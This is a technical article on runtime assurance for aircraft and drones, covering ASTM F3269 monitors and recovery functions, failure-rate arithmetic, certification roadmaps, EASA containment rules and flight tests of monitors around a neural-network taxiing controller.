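To set the threshold, the designer works backwards from the bound. From 20 metres per second, the drone needs 50 metres to brake. It also keeps moving before the brakes take effect, and the 2017 edition divides this time into three delays. If they come to half a second in total, the distances add up like this:

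| Step | Time | Distance at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Input delay: sensing and checking the data | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Decision delay: monitor and switch | 0.1 s | 2 m |
| Recovery delay: until braking begins | 0.3 s | 6 m |
| Braking to a stop | 5 s | 50 m |
| Safety buffer | – | 15 m |
| **Trigger threshold** | | **75 m** |

The delays and the buffer are invented, but the method works for any vehicle. The drone crosses the threshold at 75 metres, begins braking at 65 and stops 15 metres from the wall.

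That buffer provides less margin than it seems to. If the autopilot accelerated towards the wall during the half-second delay, as in the earlier braking example, only 4 metres of the buffer would remain. With the worn motor from that example, the drone would hit the wall at about 3 metres per second even if the autopilot did nothing wrong during the delay.

The threshold should also depend on speed. The same calculation gives about 33 metres at 10 metres per second and 143 metres at 30, so a fixed threshold of 75 metres would trigger too early for a slow drone and too late to save a fast one. ASTM allows thresholds that the computer recalculates in flight, but notes that they may be imprecise and need an extra margin.

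Widening every margin would bring back the nuisance activations that troubled F-16 pilots. ASTM recommends that designers set an acceptable false alarm rate in the specification, but it does not suggest a figure.

### Giving control back

After a takeover, the drone may return to the safe side of the threshold, and the monitor can then give control back to the autopilot. If it cannot return, the recovery function may keep flying it safely between the threshold and the bound. If the recovery function cannot keep it there, the drone crosses the bound and the RTA system has failed.

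Returning control too early causes chattering, or repeated switching back and forth. In the example, the threshold distance shrinks as the drone slows, so the drone stops exactly at the threshold, 15 metres from the wall. If the monitor returns control there and the autopilot flies forward again, another takeover follows at once. The designer could require the drone to back away to 30 metres first and the autopilot to give sensible commands for a few seconds. ASTM recommends preventing chattering but doesn't prescribe a method.

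The monitor has to check the autopilot's commands to determine whether the autopilot has recovered, because while the recovery function is flying the drone, the drone's behaviour doesn't show what the autopilot would do. Auto GCAS has the same problem with pilots. It returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain, whether or not the pilot has regained consciousness, and relies on being able to take over again.

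Some recoveries should be permanent. The 2017 edition separates temporary recoveries from terminal ones. A temporary recovery, such as the F-16's pull-up, ends by returning control. A terminal recovery, such as the cargo drone's flight termination, lasts until the flight is over.

### Coverage

An RTA system protects an aircraft only in conditions where both the monitor and a recovery function work. ASTM calls these conditions the coverage and defines them with sets:

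D(RTA) = [D(RF₁) ∪ D(RF₂) ∪ …] ∩ [D(M₁) ∪ D(M₂) ∪ …]

Each D(RF) is the set of conditions in which engineers can show, before flight, that a particular recovery function works. Each D(M) is the corresponding set for a monitor. The symbol ∪ combines sets, and ∩ keeps only what two sets have in common.

Suppose the drone's range sensor can detect a wall up to 100 metres away. At 24 metres per second the trigger threshold is 99 metres. Above that speed the drone would have to start reacting before the sensor could detect the wall, so faster flight is outside the coverage even though the brakes still work. If the sensor works only in daylight, night flight is also outside it, unless the designer adds a second monitor that uses radar.

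Nagarajan and colleagues describe coverage as a process in which the designer lists the conditions the complex function is meant to operate in and looks for gaps. For each gap, the designer must either add a new monitor or recovery function or prohibit flight in those conditions. ASTM requires that the system be used only within its coverage.

The F-16 does not follow this rule. Auto GCAS goes on standby when the landing gear is down, and the pilot keeps flying without it. That is acceptable because pilots are allowed to land without automatic protection. An unassured autopilot is not allowed to, so landing would require either another monitor and recovery function or an assured program to land the aircraft.

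The formula can overstate coverage. If the only monitor detects low battery charge and the only recovery function is braking, every condition in which both work counts as covered. But braking does not recharge a battery, and no monitor detects the walls that braking could keep the vehicle from hitting. With more than one hazard, a careful designer would calculate coverage separately for each and count only the recovery functions that address it.

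Coverage may also consist of separate regions. A recovery might work in a slow hover and in fast forward flight but not at the speeds in between, so an aircraft would have to leave coverage to get from one to the other.

### Multiplying two failure rates

The case for the standard rests on a strong claim, made in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), that the architecture keeps any unexpected behavior by the learned component from affecting safety.

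Simple arithmetic makes this look achievable. If an autopilot misbehaves dangerously once in 1,000 hours and the guard (the monitor, switch and recovery function together) fails once in 10,000 demands, then:

10⁻³ per hour × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷ per hour

That is one dangerous event in 10 million hours. This rate is still a hundred times the limit for catastrophic failures, but it is far lower than either of the two fairly ordinary components could achieve alone.

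The multiplication is valid only if the guard is no more likely to fail when the autopilot misbehaves than at any other time. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) explain in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* why this is usually false for complex software. In careful experiments, programs written by separate teams did not fail independently. Some situations are harder than others, and a situation that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too. For two such programs, the chance that both fail is the product of their individual chances plus a covariance, which measures the extent to which the same situations are hard for both.

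The extra term can be much bigger than the product. Suppose fog and low sun affect 1 per cent of flying hours, and those hours account for 90 per cent of both the autopilot's misbehaviour and the guard's failures. Suppose also that the guard's failure rate of one in 10,000 is an average over all flying hours. In the bad conditions, the autopilot misbehaves about once in 11 hours and the guard fails about once in 111 demands. Over all flying hours, the two then fail together about once in 123,000 hours instead of once in 10 million.

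Other kinds of dependence do similar damage. The table uses invented figures and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Dangerous events |
|---|---|
| The failures are independent | 1 in 10 million hours |
| The same bad conditions affect both autopilot and guard | 1 in about 123,000 hours |
| A shared sensor misleads both once in 100,000 hours | 1 in about 99,000 hours |
| The drone spends 1% of its hours outside the coverage | 1 in about 99,000 hours |
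| 1% of misbehaviour creates a hazard that no monitor checks for | 1 in about 99,000 hours |

A better guard would hardly improve the last three results. Even a perfect monitor cannot detect a wall if the sensor reports open air.

Littlewood and Rushby use an Airbus A340 flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 to show how designers can overlook a hazard. Two engines lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the healthier one was supposed to command the pumps. Both had faults, and the one selected as healthier could not send anything.

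A separate device measured the fuel and could have warned the crew, but another computer ignored its warnings unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably wanted to avoid false alarms. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.

Littlewood and Rushby conclude that monitors should check the conditions that keep the whole aircraft safe, such as having fuel in the right tanks, instead of whether each component meets its own specification. F3269 allows this because a monitor can observe the larger system, but someone still has to identify the right conditions.

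### A guard that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby also found a way to keep much of the multiplication. They began with the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One depends on about 100,000 lines of software, which nobody could plausibly call free of faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

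For a simple guard like that, they replace its failure rate with the probability that it contains any dangerous design fault. If it contains none, it catches every failure it is meant to catch. If it contains one, they assume the worst, that it misses every failure. For an aircraft with a monitor, the rate of dangerous failures is then at most:

M + F × P

F is the failure rate of the complex function, P is the probability that the guard is imperfect, and M is the rate of failures caused by anything the two share, such as a sensor.

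This multiplication does not require the autopilot and the guard to fail independently. Any design fault in the guard is present when engineers finish building it, so its existence cannot depend on later conditions such as fog. If the autopilot fails once in 1,000 hours and assessors are 99.99 per cent confident that the guard is perfect, F × P is again one in 10 million hours.

However, the figure of one in 10 million is now an average of two possibilities. If the guard is sound, the failures it covers cause no accidents. If it is flawed, every aircraft in the fleet has the same flaw, and the accident rate could be as high as one in 1,000 hours. The average therefore reflects confidence in the guard and does not predict any one fleet's accident rate.

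Such confidence has to rest on a very simple design, mathematical proof and extensive testing, and a single failure in testing invalidates the claim. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, later extended the reasoning to a guard that is only "quasi-perfect".

A guard can also cause accidents by taking over when it should not. An autopilot that works well does not reduce this risk. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that designers need either very strong evidence against false alarms or a response that does little harm. A false command to roll and pull up could kill the pilots, whereas a false fuel warning in the A340 would only have sent them to a checklist.

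### What defenders of the approach can answer

Hobbs and colleagues describe a school of thought that would certify an advanced controller by verifying the parts around it. If those parts meet level A, they can be trusted as much as any other level A equipment. Defenders of RTA can then make their case without multiplying failure rates, because it no longer depends on how often the autopilot behaves incorrectly.

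This also affects how easily the autopilot can be updated. If the safety case used the autopilot's failure rate, a new version that failed ten times as often would raise the calculated risk tenfold, and regulators would have good reason to examine every update. If the runtime assurance system could keep the aircraft safe however often the autopilot failed, regulators could reasonably require less review, as long as the new version did not cause too many takeovers or create hazards the monitor was not designed to detect.

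Shared sensors and overlooked hazards can also cause problems in systems without RTA, such as the conventional, certified flight controls on Qantas Flight 72. F3269 at least requires designers to check their data, calculate their coverage and account for every delay.

The reply is convincing when the danger is easy to describe physically, such as a collision with terrain, but much weaker for a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. Checking that the network's output is within a sensible range will not reveal that it has mistaken a road for the runway, and a monitor that could detect this error would have to solve much the same problem as the network. Fenn and colleagues warn that extra monitoring adds complexity and can make the monitor itself harder to verify.

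The standard could also do more about faults that affect both the monitor and the complex function. It has no numbered requirement that explicitly makes the two use separate sensors, although consistency checks do compare independent measurements. In *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products*, a set of recommendations for NASA, Brat and Pai (2023) more directly call for a monitor that keeps working in any conditions that cause the watched system to fail. The electrical fault behind the crash in South Korea is the kind of shared cause they want to rule out.

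Brat and Pai agree with most of F3269 but reject the idea that a guard can replace assurance of the complex function. They think that function must still be assured, both as a second line of defence and because designers cannot foresee every interaction between the parts. They also argue that ASTM's own warning against poor complex functions supports this, because somebody needs a standard for judging whether a function is poor.

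The earlier figures support Brat and Pai. Making the autopilot ten times as reliable cuts the danger from coverage gaps, and from hazards that no monitor checks for, by about a factor of ten, while making the guard ten times as reliable barely reduces either. For a neural network, however, engineers still lack an accepted way to produce the assurance Brat and Pai demand, which is the difficulty that led ASTM to write the standard.

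## What aviation authorities accept, 2021 to 2026

Only an aviation authority can decide whether following an ASTM standard satisfies the law. The law often requires a result, for example that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, without prescribing how to achieve it. A manufacturer therefore needs a means of compliance, which is a method of showing that its aircraft achieves the result. An authority can accept a standard as a means of compliance for anyone or only for a single project. Many published standards have neither kind of approval.

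ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (F3269, 2017) says that applicants are expected to use it as a means of compliance. In 2020, Collins Aerospace described the goal as a standard detailed enough for the FAA to agree that monitors built to it were sufficient. The 2021 edition still treats this as a future result, anticipating that the practice "will provide a means to accept" functions that have been difficult to certify.

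### Whether any authority has accepted F3269

As of December 2026, there is no public record of the FAA or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepting F3269 as a means of compliance, or of any aircraft being approved by following it. An unpublished approval could exist, because authorities and manufacturers often keep their agreements on individual projects confidential.

Formal acceptance of a standard is easy to recognise because the FAA announces it in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. In May 2022 ASTM sent the FAA a different standard, F3586, on the identification signal that most drones in the United States must broadcast. That August the FAA announced in *Accepted Means of Compliance; Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) that it accepted the standard, with some additions of its own. It uses similar notices for small aeroplanes,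 such as *Accepted Means of Compliance (MOC); Airworthiness Standards* (2024).

According to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA places document detailing compliance of remote ID UAS requirements*, a means of compliance for the remote identification rule must cover the minimum performance the rule demands and the tests that demonstrate it. F3269 would have trouble meeting the same requirement because it describes an architecture and sets no minimum performance. An authority that accepted it would still have to decide how reliable each monitor and recovery must be.

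Applicants can also use a standard that an authority has not generally accepted. In a status list for the standards body RTCA, the FAA (2024) said it did not plan to revise its own approval document to use a newer standard for drone radio links, but that applicants were free to propose it. A manufacturer could presumably propose F3269 in the same way, and would then have to persuade the authority to accept it.

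In Europe, EASA's *Formulation of means of compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* lists the industry standards the agency recognises for light drones. F3269 was not on the list in November 2025. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2025), which covers the systems of higher-risk drones, refers to an ASTM standard on safety assessment but not to F3269.

That document also conflicts with the central idea of F3269. If several parts of a drone together prevent a catastrophe, EASA allows some of them a lower assurance level than usual, but two must still reach at least level C and the rest at least level D. F3269 does not require a monitored autopilot to reach any level. A manufacturer who wanted to fly an unassured autopilot on a high-risk drone would therefore have to negotiate different requirements with EASA.

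So far, the standard's visible role is as design guidance. NASA built its EVAA software with F3269 in mind. Even in the FAA-sponsored study of how to certify this kind of protection on light aircraft, F3269 appears only in the description of the test software, and the argument for certification relies on other documents.

### A certification case for light aircraft

LeClair and colleagues published that study in July 2024 as a certification roadmap. It covers single-engine piston aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds and carries a notice that it is not FAA policy. It proposes how an applicant could use existing rules for autopilots, terrain warnings, traffic collision avoidance and digital maps to certify an automatic ground collision avoidance system, for which no complete means of compliance existed.

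LeClair and colleagues argue that normal flight is the wrong starting point for analyzing the safety of a system that acts only when a crash is already likely. The usual analysis starts there and estimates how often a new function might make the flight dangerous. A failure rate of one in 1,000 would be unacceptable in a normal autopilot, but a recovery system with that rate is far better than nothing in an aircraft about to hit a mountain.

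They take their alternative from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells airline pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too close. Engineers judge TCAS by its risk ratio:

risk ratio = collisions with the system ÷ collisions without it

A risk ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every collision and causes none, a ratio of 1 means that it makes no difference, and a ratio above 1 means that it causes more collisions than it prevents. One sentence in the roadmap inverts the ratio, but the roadmap's formula and discussion agree with this reading. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when only one of the two aircraft has it, which is a risk ratio of about 0.125.

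For ground collisions, the numerator has three parts. The first is collisions in conditions where the system is not designed to act, for instance with the landing gear down. The second is collisions where the system tries to recover the aircraft and fails. The third is collisions the system causes by taking over an aircraft that was in no danger.

Suppose that a fleet would have 100 ground collisions in 40 million flight hours without the system. This is 2.5 per million hours, which is close to what the real figures suggest. US general aviation had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours in fiscal year 2019, and the research that Hook and colleagues cite estimates that ground collision avoidance could prevent up to 26 per cent of fatal accidents. Suppose also that 15 of the 100 collisions are outside the system's design, that it fails in five more, and that it causes 10 new ones. Then:

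risk ratio = (15 + 5 + 10) ÷ 100 = 0.30

The system prevents 80 collisions and causes 10, so the fleet has 70 fewer. The ratio would reach 1 if the system caused 80.

### How bad each failure is, and how often it may happen

The roadmap sorts the system's failures by severity and proposes a limit for most of them.

| Event | Proposed class | Proposed limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nuisance activation | Minor | Once in 1,000 hours when cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains; once in 10 hours when flying continuously at the lowest normal clearance |
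| Erroneous activation at a safe height | Major | Once in 10,000 hours, the usual limit for this class of aircraft |
| Erroneous activation that creates a risk of collision | Hazardous | Once in 100,000 hours en route; once in 10,000 hours near airports |
| Recovery that fails to clear the terrain | Catastrophic | Once in 1,000 hours |

LeClair and colleagues classify the failure as minor if the system simply stops working, because the pilot is no worse off than in an aircraft without it.

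The proposal takes its limits on hazardous activations from the FAA's guidance on false instructions from TCAS. For the lightest aircraft, the normal limit for a hazardous failure is once in 100,000 hours, so the proposal is ten times looser near airports and no looser elsewhere. For an airliner, the normal limit is closer to once in 10 million hours, so the TCAS guidance allows up to a thousand times the usual rate. LeClair and colleagues read this as recognition that a safety system can be worth having even if it occasionally creates a danger.

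These limits apply to takeovers that create a *risk* of collision, and most of those should end with the pilot switching the system off. Calculating a risk ratio from the limits therefore requires knowing how often the pilot fails to do so. If a tenth of the hours in the fleet above are near airports, a system that only just met the limits would have 400 dangerous takeovers near airports and 360 elsewhere, or 760 in all.

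| Share of dangerous takeovers that end in a collision | Collisions caused | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 0.28 |
| 5% | 38 | 0.58 |
| 10.5% | 80 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 152 | 1.72 |

A system could meet both limits and still cause more collisions than it prevented if pilots failed to stop dangerous takeovers more than about one time in ten. The limits usefully cap faults, but an applicant would also have to show that the risk ratio was below 1, which requires evidence about pilots as well as software.

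Even a system that never worked would meet the limit of one failed recovery per 1,000 hours, because the fleet has only 2.5 ground collisions per million hours to prevent. The limit makes sense for equipment being out of order, which is how the TCAS guidance uses it. For recoveries, the useful figure is in the roadmap's discussion, which allows no more than one failure in every 1,000 dives that need the system. In the University of Tulsa evaluation, EVAA failed in about 15 of every 1,000 simulated situations, though these were random and included many that a real pilot would seldom meet.

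EVAA was further from the nuisance goals. In the Tulsa recordings of real flights, it would have taken over about twice an hour, 20 times the rate allowed by the looser of the two goals. Most of those activations were near runways, where neither goal applies. LeClair and colleagues suggest aggressively suppressing activations during take-off and landing, which would reduce both nuisance activations and dangerous takeovers at low height.

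### Keeping the new system separate from the autopilot

Whether an erroneous activation is major or hazardous depends largely on how the system is connected. In the roadmap's preferred design, the collision avoidance software sends commands to a certified autopilot instead of controlling the aircraft directly. The autopilot has its own monitors and limits, and it handles these commands much as it would handle commands from a navigation system.

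If a fault makes the collision avoidance software command the steepest possible turn, the autopilot still rolls the aircraft at its normal, gentle rate and stops at its normal bank limit. LeClair and colleagues call this a command hardover. In a servo hardover, the motor that moves a control surface drives it as far as it can go, which is much more violent and leaves the pilot less time to respond. If the autopilot's limits are independent of the collision avoidance software, no single fault in that software can cause a servo hardover.

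With this separation, LeClair and colleagues assign assurance level C to the collision avoidance software. Without it, the applicant would have to treat the software as part of the autopilot and find another way to rule out a servo hardover. The separation also saves money, since an owner could keep an existing autopilot.

The separation makes nuisance activations more likely on low flights through mountains, because a gentle autopilot has to start its recovery early. LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the system to take over with 4 to 10 seconds of available reaction time when a civilian pilot is unaware of the danger. The F-16's system takes over only when less than a second is left.

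The safety argument also relies on the pilot to stop a wrong command, which can fly the aircraft into a hill even at a gentle rate. The roadmap therefore calls for distinct visual and spoken alerts, a way to disconnect the system immediately, and emergency procedures in the flight manual. It raises the class to hazardous in cloud because the pilot has to compare instruments to recognize a wrong takeover, rather than simply looking outside as in daylight and clear air.

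A system meant for pilots who have passed out can still rely on the pilot when it activates by mistake. Software faults are unrelated to fainting, so the pilot is usually healthy when this happens. This reasoning fails if one cause affects both the pilot and the system, as when the electrical failure in South Korea disoriented the F-16's pilot and disabled the aircraft's protection.

Autopilot limits in existing flight manuals are another obstacle. In a Piper Cherokee with one common Garmin autopilot, the pilot must disconnect the autopilot below 800 feet above the ground, or below 200 feet on an approach. A ground collision avoidance system has to work below those heights. LeClair and colleagues think manufacturers could amend the limits to allow emergency use.

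### What would count as proof

LeClair and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX to argue that an applicant must show that the system will rarely cause accidents, as well as that it prevents them. Flight testing cannot prove this. To be 95 per cent confident that dangerous takeovers happen less than once in 100,000 hours, a test team would need about 300,000 hours without one, and Blackbird flew 61 hours. The roadmap relies instead on large numbers of randomised simulations, which can cover far more situations but can only reproduce the errors that engineers thought to include.

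The comparison with TCAS also has limits. TCAS normally gives an instruction, which the pilot can reject if it looks wrong, whereas automatic ground collision avoidance moves the aircraft first. According to the roadmap, authorities have already accepted the principle of automatic avoidance, because standards exist for connecting TCAS to an autopilot. The precedent helps, but pilots usually have more time in a mid-air encounter than after a false command near the ground.

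Terrain displays are a rival approach that does not take control from the pilot. Viola (2026), in *Close Calls Improving Safety Across the NAS*, told US senators that these displays, on the instrument panel and on portable devices, had cut the rate of fatal CFIT accidents in general aviation by about 80 per cent. The FAA had achieved this by making the equipment easier to use, without issuing a new rule. Displays cannot help an unconscious pilot, and LeClair and colleagues still consider the remaining accident rate unacceptable.

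Cheaper warnings do make automatic takeover harder to justify, though, because they leave fewer collisions for it to prevent, so engineers can tolerate fewer faults in the system. If better displays cut the example fleet's 100 collisions to 20 and the system still prevented four-fifths of them, it would break even when about one dangerous takeover in 48 ended in a crash, instead of one in ten.

### The emergency landing precedent

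Emergency Autoland, made by the American avionics company Garmin, can take over a small aircraft and land it if the pilot becomes incapacitated. A passenger can press a button to start it, or it can engage by itself if the pilot stops responding. It chooses a runway, broadcasts the planned landing by radio, lands and brings the aircraft to a stop. The FAA first certified it in 2020, on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop.

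An airliner that routinely lands automatically in fog needs duplicate equipment, because a single fault near the runway could be fatal. Regulators accepted less redundancy for an aircraft whose pilot has collapsed, since the alternative is probably a crash. LeClair and colleagues rely on this precedent in their roadmap, and assume that regulators would make the same allowance for an aircraft about to hit a hill.

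The first known use in a real emergency came in December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air landed itself near Denver after losing cabin pressure. The system engaged automatically, and the operator said the two pilots were conscious and decided to leave it in control because of the icing, cloud and mountains around them. The landing is good evidence that the equipment works outside a test programme, but weaker evidence that it saved lives, since the pilots might have landed safely themselves.

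Mistaken activation, the risk that matters most to a regulator, is also easier to handle with Emergency Autoland than with a collision avoidance system. If Autoland engages by mistake during cruise, the pilot usually has minutes to notice and cancel it. A collision avoidance system may engage by mistake a few hundred feet above the ground. The Autoland precedent supports accepting a system that sometimes fails to save an aircraft, but it gives much less guidance on how often a system may endanger one.

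### A boundary instead of a better autopilot

European authorities have gone further in letting a monitor reduce the assurance that the rest of an aircraft needs. They do it for drones, through a method called the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) describes SORA as a way to match the evidence an operator must provide to the risk of the planned flight. The operator assesses the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft, and the result is one of six levels, from SAIL I to SAIL VI. (SAIL stands for specific assurance and integrity level.)

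Unmanned Airspace's *EASA finalises means of compliance for SAIL III* reports that declarations of compliance can be used for drones at SAIL III, while at SAIL IV the designer needs a design verification report. The same drone can fall at different levels depending on where it flies. A drone that stays over empty fields needs less evidence than one that crosses a town, because it is less likely to hurt anyone if it crashes.

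The German Aerospace Center (DLR) designed its cargo drone around this idea in the Automated Low Altitude Air Delivery (ALAADy) project. The cargo drone example in F3269, in which a monitor ends the flight if the drone crosses a boundary, comes from this project. DLR studied drones that would carry about a tonne of freight over thinly populated land, below most other air traffic, and converted a gyrocopter into a smaller demonstrator.

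An invented example shows why such a boundary can replace a lot of work on the autopilot. Suppose that the autopilot loses control once in 10,000 hours and that a crash kills anyone within 1,000 square metres. In farmland with five people per square kilometre, that means 0.005 deaths per crash on average. In a nearby town with 2,000 people per square kilometre, it means two. If one in ten uncontrolled flights reaches the town, then:

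10⁻⁴ × (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 2) ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour

Now add a boundary monitor and termination system that stops 99 of every 100 drones heading for the town:

10⁻⁴ × (0.999 × 0.005 + 0.001 × 2) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

The risk falls by a factor of about 29, although the drone crashes just as often. To achieve the same reduction by improving the autopilot alone, engineers would have to make it lose control only once in about 290,000 hours. The boundary system is also much simpler to verify, because it needs only the drone's position and the distance it will travel while coming down.

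Nagarajan and colleagues point out that a monitor can also check other limits the risk assessment depends on, including altitude, speed and flight duration.

EASA has accepted this use of runtime assurance without accepting F3269. Its table of standards lists an adopted means of compliance for "enhanced containment" under an earlier version of SORA. Enhanced containment is EASA's term for keeping a drone out of neighbouring areas where it could do more harm. Work on means of compliance for the low and medium containment levels in the current version was still under way in November 2025.

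The method works less well as the population below gets denser. At SAIL V and VI, EASA assumes that losing a drone even inside its permitted area will kill someone, unless the applicant can show otherwise, so ending a flight by mistake counts as catastrophic. The drone in the example could have one false termination every 10,000 hours over farmland and add only 5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, but each false termination over the town would kill two people.

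The termination system on such a drone therefore has to meet demanding targets. EASA limits catastrophic failures to once in 10 million hours at SAIL V and once in 100 million at SAIL VI, with assurance level B for both. These limits are looser than the airliner limit of once in a billion hours at level A, but meeting them removes most of the saving that made the boundary attractive. EASA allows a lower class if the operator keeps people away from the area below, so the saving again depends on flying over empty land.

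### Machine learning in aircraft

EASA's means of compliance for high-risk drones does not cover machine learning, even with runtime monitoring. An applicant who wants to use machine learning has to contact the agency early and agree on a specific approach.

In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal builds on the agency's earlier guidance, which centres on what EASA calls learning assurance. This requires developers to justify the training data, the training process and the tests, and to define the conditions in which the trained model may operate. Monitoring detects when the model is outside those conditions, and provides an extra layer of protection if the other evidence leaves too much risk.

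This is close to the position of Brat and Pai, who want assurance of the learned function as well as a guard around it. It differs more from F3269, under which the safety case can depend entirely on the guard.

Learning assurance needs a detailed engineering standard, as conventional software has in DO-178C. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle and aerospace industries, and its European counterpart EUROCAE began working together in 2019 to write one, ARP6983/ED-324. It was still a draft in mid-2025. The draft deals with models that developers train before use and then freeze, so it would not cover a flight controller that keeps learning in flight, such as the adaptive neural network in F3269's third appendix. Runtime assurance is still the most developed proposal for such a system.

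The FAA has set out principles but has not said publicly that a monitor can replace assurance. In its AI roadmap, the FAA says developers should work within existing aviation safety requirements. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), which covers automation more broadly, says new systems could reduce risk but may also introduce new risks because they are complex and change pilots' work. Before the framework's release, The Air Current reported that the FAA intended it as a key reference in talks with developers of highly automated aircraft.

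Neither document specifies how much certification credit a manufacturer can claim for a monitor on a learned autopilot. Brat and Pai also wrote recommendations for the FAA, but those are advice from NASA. Each applicant still has to make the case for its own aircraft.

### Drones beyond the operator's sight

A drone flying beyond its operator's sight needs automatic protection more than one flying within it, because the operator cannot see a hill or another aircraft in its path. In the United States, operators have needed individual waivers for most such flights. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would replace these with a general rule, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains.

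The FAA published the proposal in August 2025. *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule* (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025) gives its main limits as 400 feet above the ground and 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) including cargo. A drone that heavy can kill people in a crash, so the reliability of its automation matters.

According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), a presidential order set a deadline of 2 April 2026 for the final Part 108 rule. Congress set a later deadline of 7 December 2026. The FAA missed the first deadline. On 3 December, Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July.

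Part 108 could eventually give F3269 a formal role. Under the proposal, a manufacturer would declare that its drone meets standards the FAA has accepted, instead of obtaining a traditional airworthiness certificate. The FAA could include F3269 among those standards, perhaps with additions that set the minimum performance requirements it lacks. In its *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026), the FAA also plans to use the automation framework to allow more complex drone flights.

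The most disputed part of the FAA's proposal concerns aircraft that do not broadcast their position. Many light aircraft do, and a drone can use those broadcasts to stay clear of them, but the others are much harder to detect. Radar or cameras could help detect them but would add weight and expense. The FAA proposed to close much of this gap by changing who must give way. In some circumstances, the pilot of a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast would have to avoid the drone. This rule would not apply near airports, in busy controlled airspace or over the most crowded areas.

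A pilot may struggle to see a small drone in time to avoid it, so the legal duty may not prevent many collisions. In January 2026 the FAA reopened the consultation on this point. Ryan reports that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for how crewed aircraft and drones would communicate and avoid each other.

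## Runtime assurance over neural networks and pilots in flight tests, 2020 to 2026

Engineers began testing runtime assurance around neural networks before any aviation authority had rules for it. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funded much of the early work through its Assured Autonomy programme. Collins Aerospace worked on the monitors with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota, and Boeing supplied the neural networks.

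### A network that steers a taxiing aircraft

The first network kept an aircraft on the centreline while it taxied. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a system of this kind. A camera on the wing, pointed towards the nose, sends 360-by-200-pixel colour images to a network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters. The network uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error) and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional controller then steers to reduce both.

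A wrong estimate can look normal. If the aircraft is 4 metres off the line but the network estimates 0.2 metres, the controller will not correct the error.

In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues searched for such errors in Boeing's experimental system. They defined a range of runway scenes and used software to search through them in a flight simulator. In some conditions, the aircraft strayed far from the centreline or left the runway. Retraining the network removed several of these failures, but a search like this cannot show that none remain.

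Collins Aerospace assumed that the network would sometimes be wrong and added monitors, following the 2017 edition of F3269. Three monitors estimated the cross-track error without using a neural network, and the system continually selected the monitor with the most trustworthy estimate.

| Monitor | How it estimates the distance from the centreline | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the velocity measured by GPS | Normally |
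| Computer vision | Finds the painted line from edges and patterns in the image | When GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations | When neither of the others is available |

The monitors are ordered by how quickly their errors grow. Suppose the GPS velocity is wrong by 0.05 metres per second and the measured acceleration by 0.02 metres per second squared. After ten seconds, the GPS position estimate is off by 0.5 metres and the inertial estimate by 1 metre. After a minute, the errors are 3 metres and 36 metres, and a 36-metre error is enough to take the aircraft off the pavement. The vision monitor therefore resets the GPS estimate whenever the line is clearly visible, and the inertial monitor starts from the best estimate available from the other two.

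The fallback had two stages, slowing down and stopping. The system chose between them using the aircraft's present position and where it would stop if it braked. For example, an aircraft taxiing at 10 metres per second, 5 degrees off the correct heading, with brakes that slow it at 2 metres per second squared, needs 25 metres to stop and drifts 2.2 metres sideways on the way. At half the speed, it needs about 6 metres and drifts about half a metre. Slowing down also gives the network time to recover and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which prevents some needless stops that would leave the aircraft standing on the runway as a hazard.

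Collins deliberately tested the system with badly trained networks. One, trained only on morning images, had to steer at four in the afternoon, and another, trained only on afternoon images, had to steer at noon. In the individual runs Collins presented, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but Collins gave neither the total number of runs nor a success rate. The team also used a formal specification to generate the software that selects the monitor and the fallback, along with a proof that the software was correct.

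Darren Cofer, who led the work at Collins, asked whether engineers can always build a monitor and a fallback that are simpler to verify than the network. Taxiing is a favourable case because GPS gives a second way to find the aircraft's position, the monitor only has to be accurate enough to keep the aircraft away from the edge, and the aircraft can stop.

### Images unlike the training data

Collins added a fourth monitor that checked whether the camera image resembled the network's training data. A neural network's accuracy depends on that data, and long afternoon shadows can ruin its estimate even when the camera is working perfectly. Auto GCAS never needed such a check because its engineers specified how to compare the flight path with the height of the ground. The terrain data may be wrong, but the comparison works the same way everywhere, including over terrain where the system was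 never tested.

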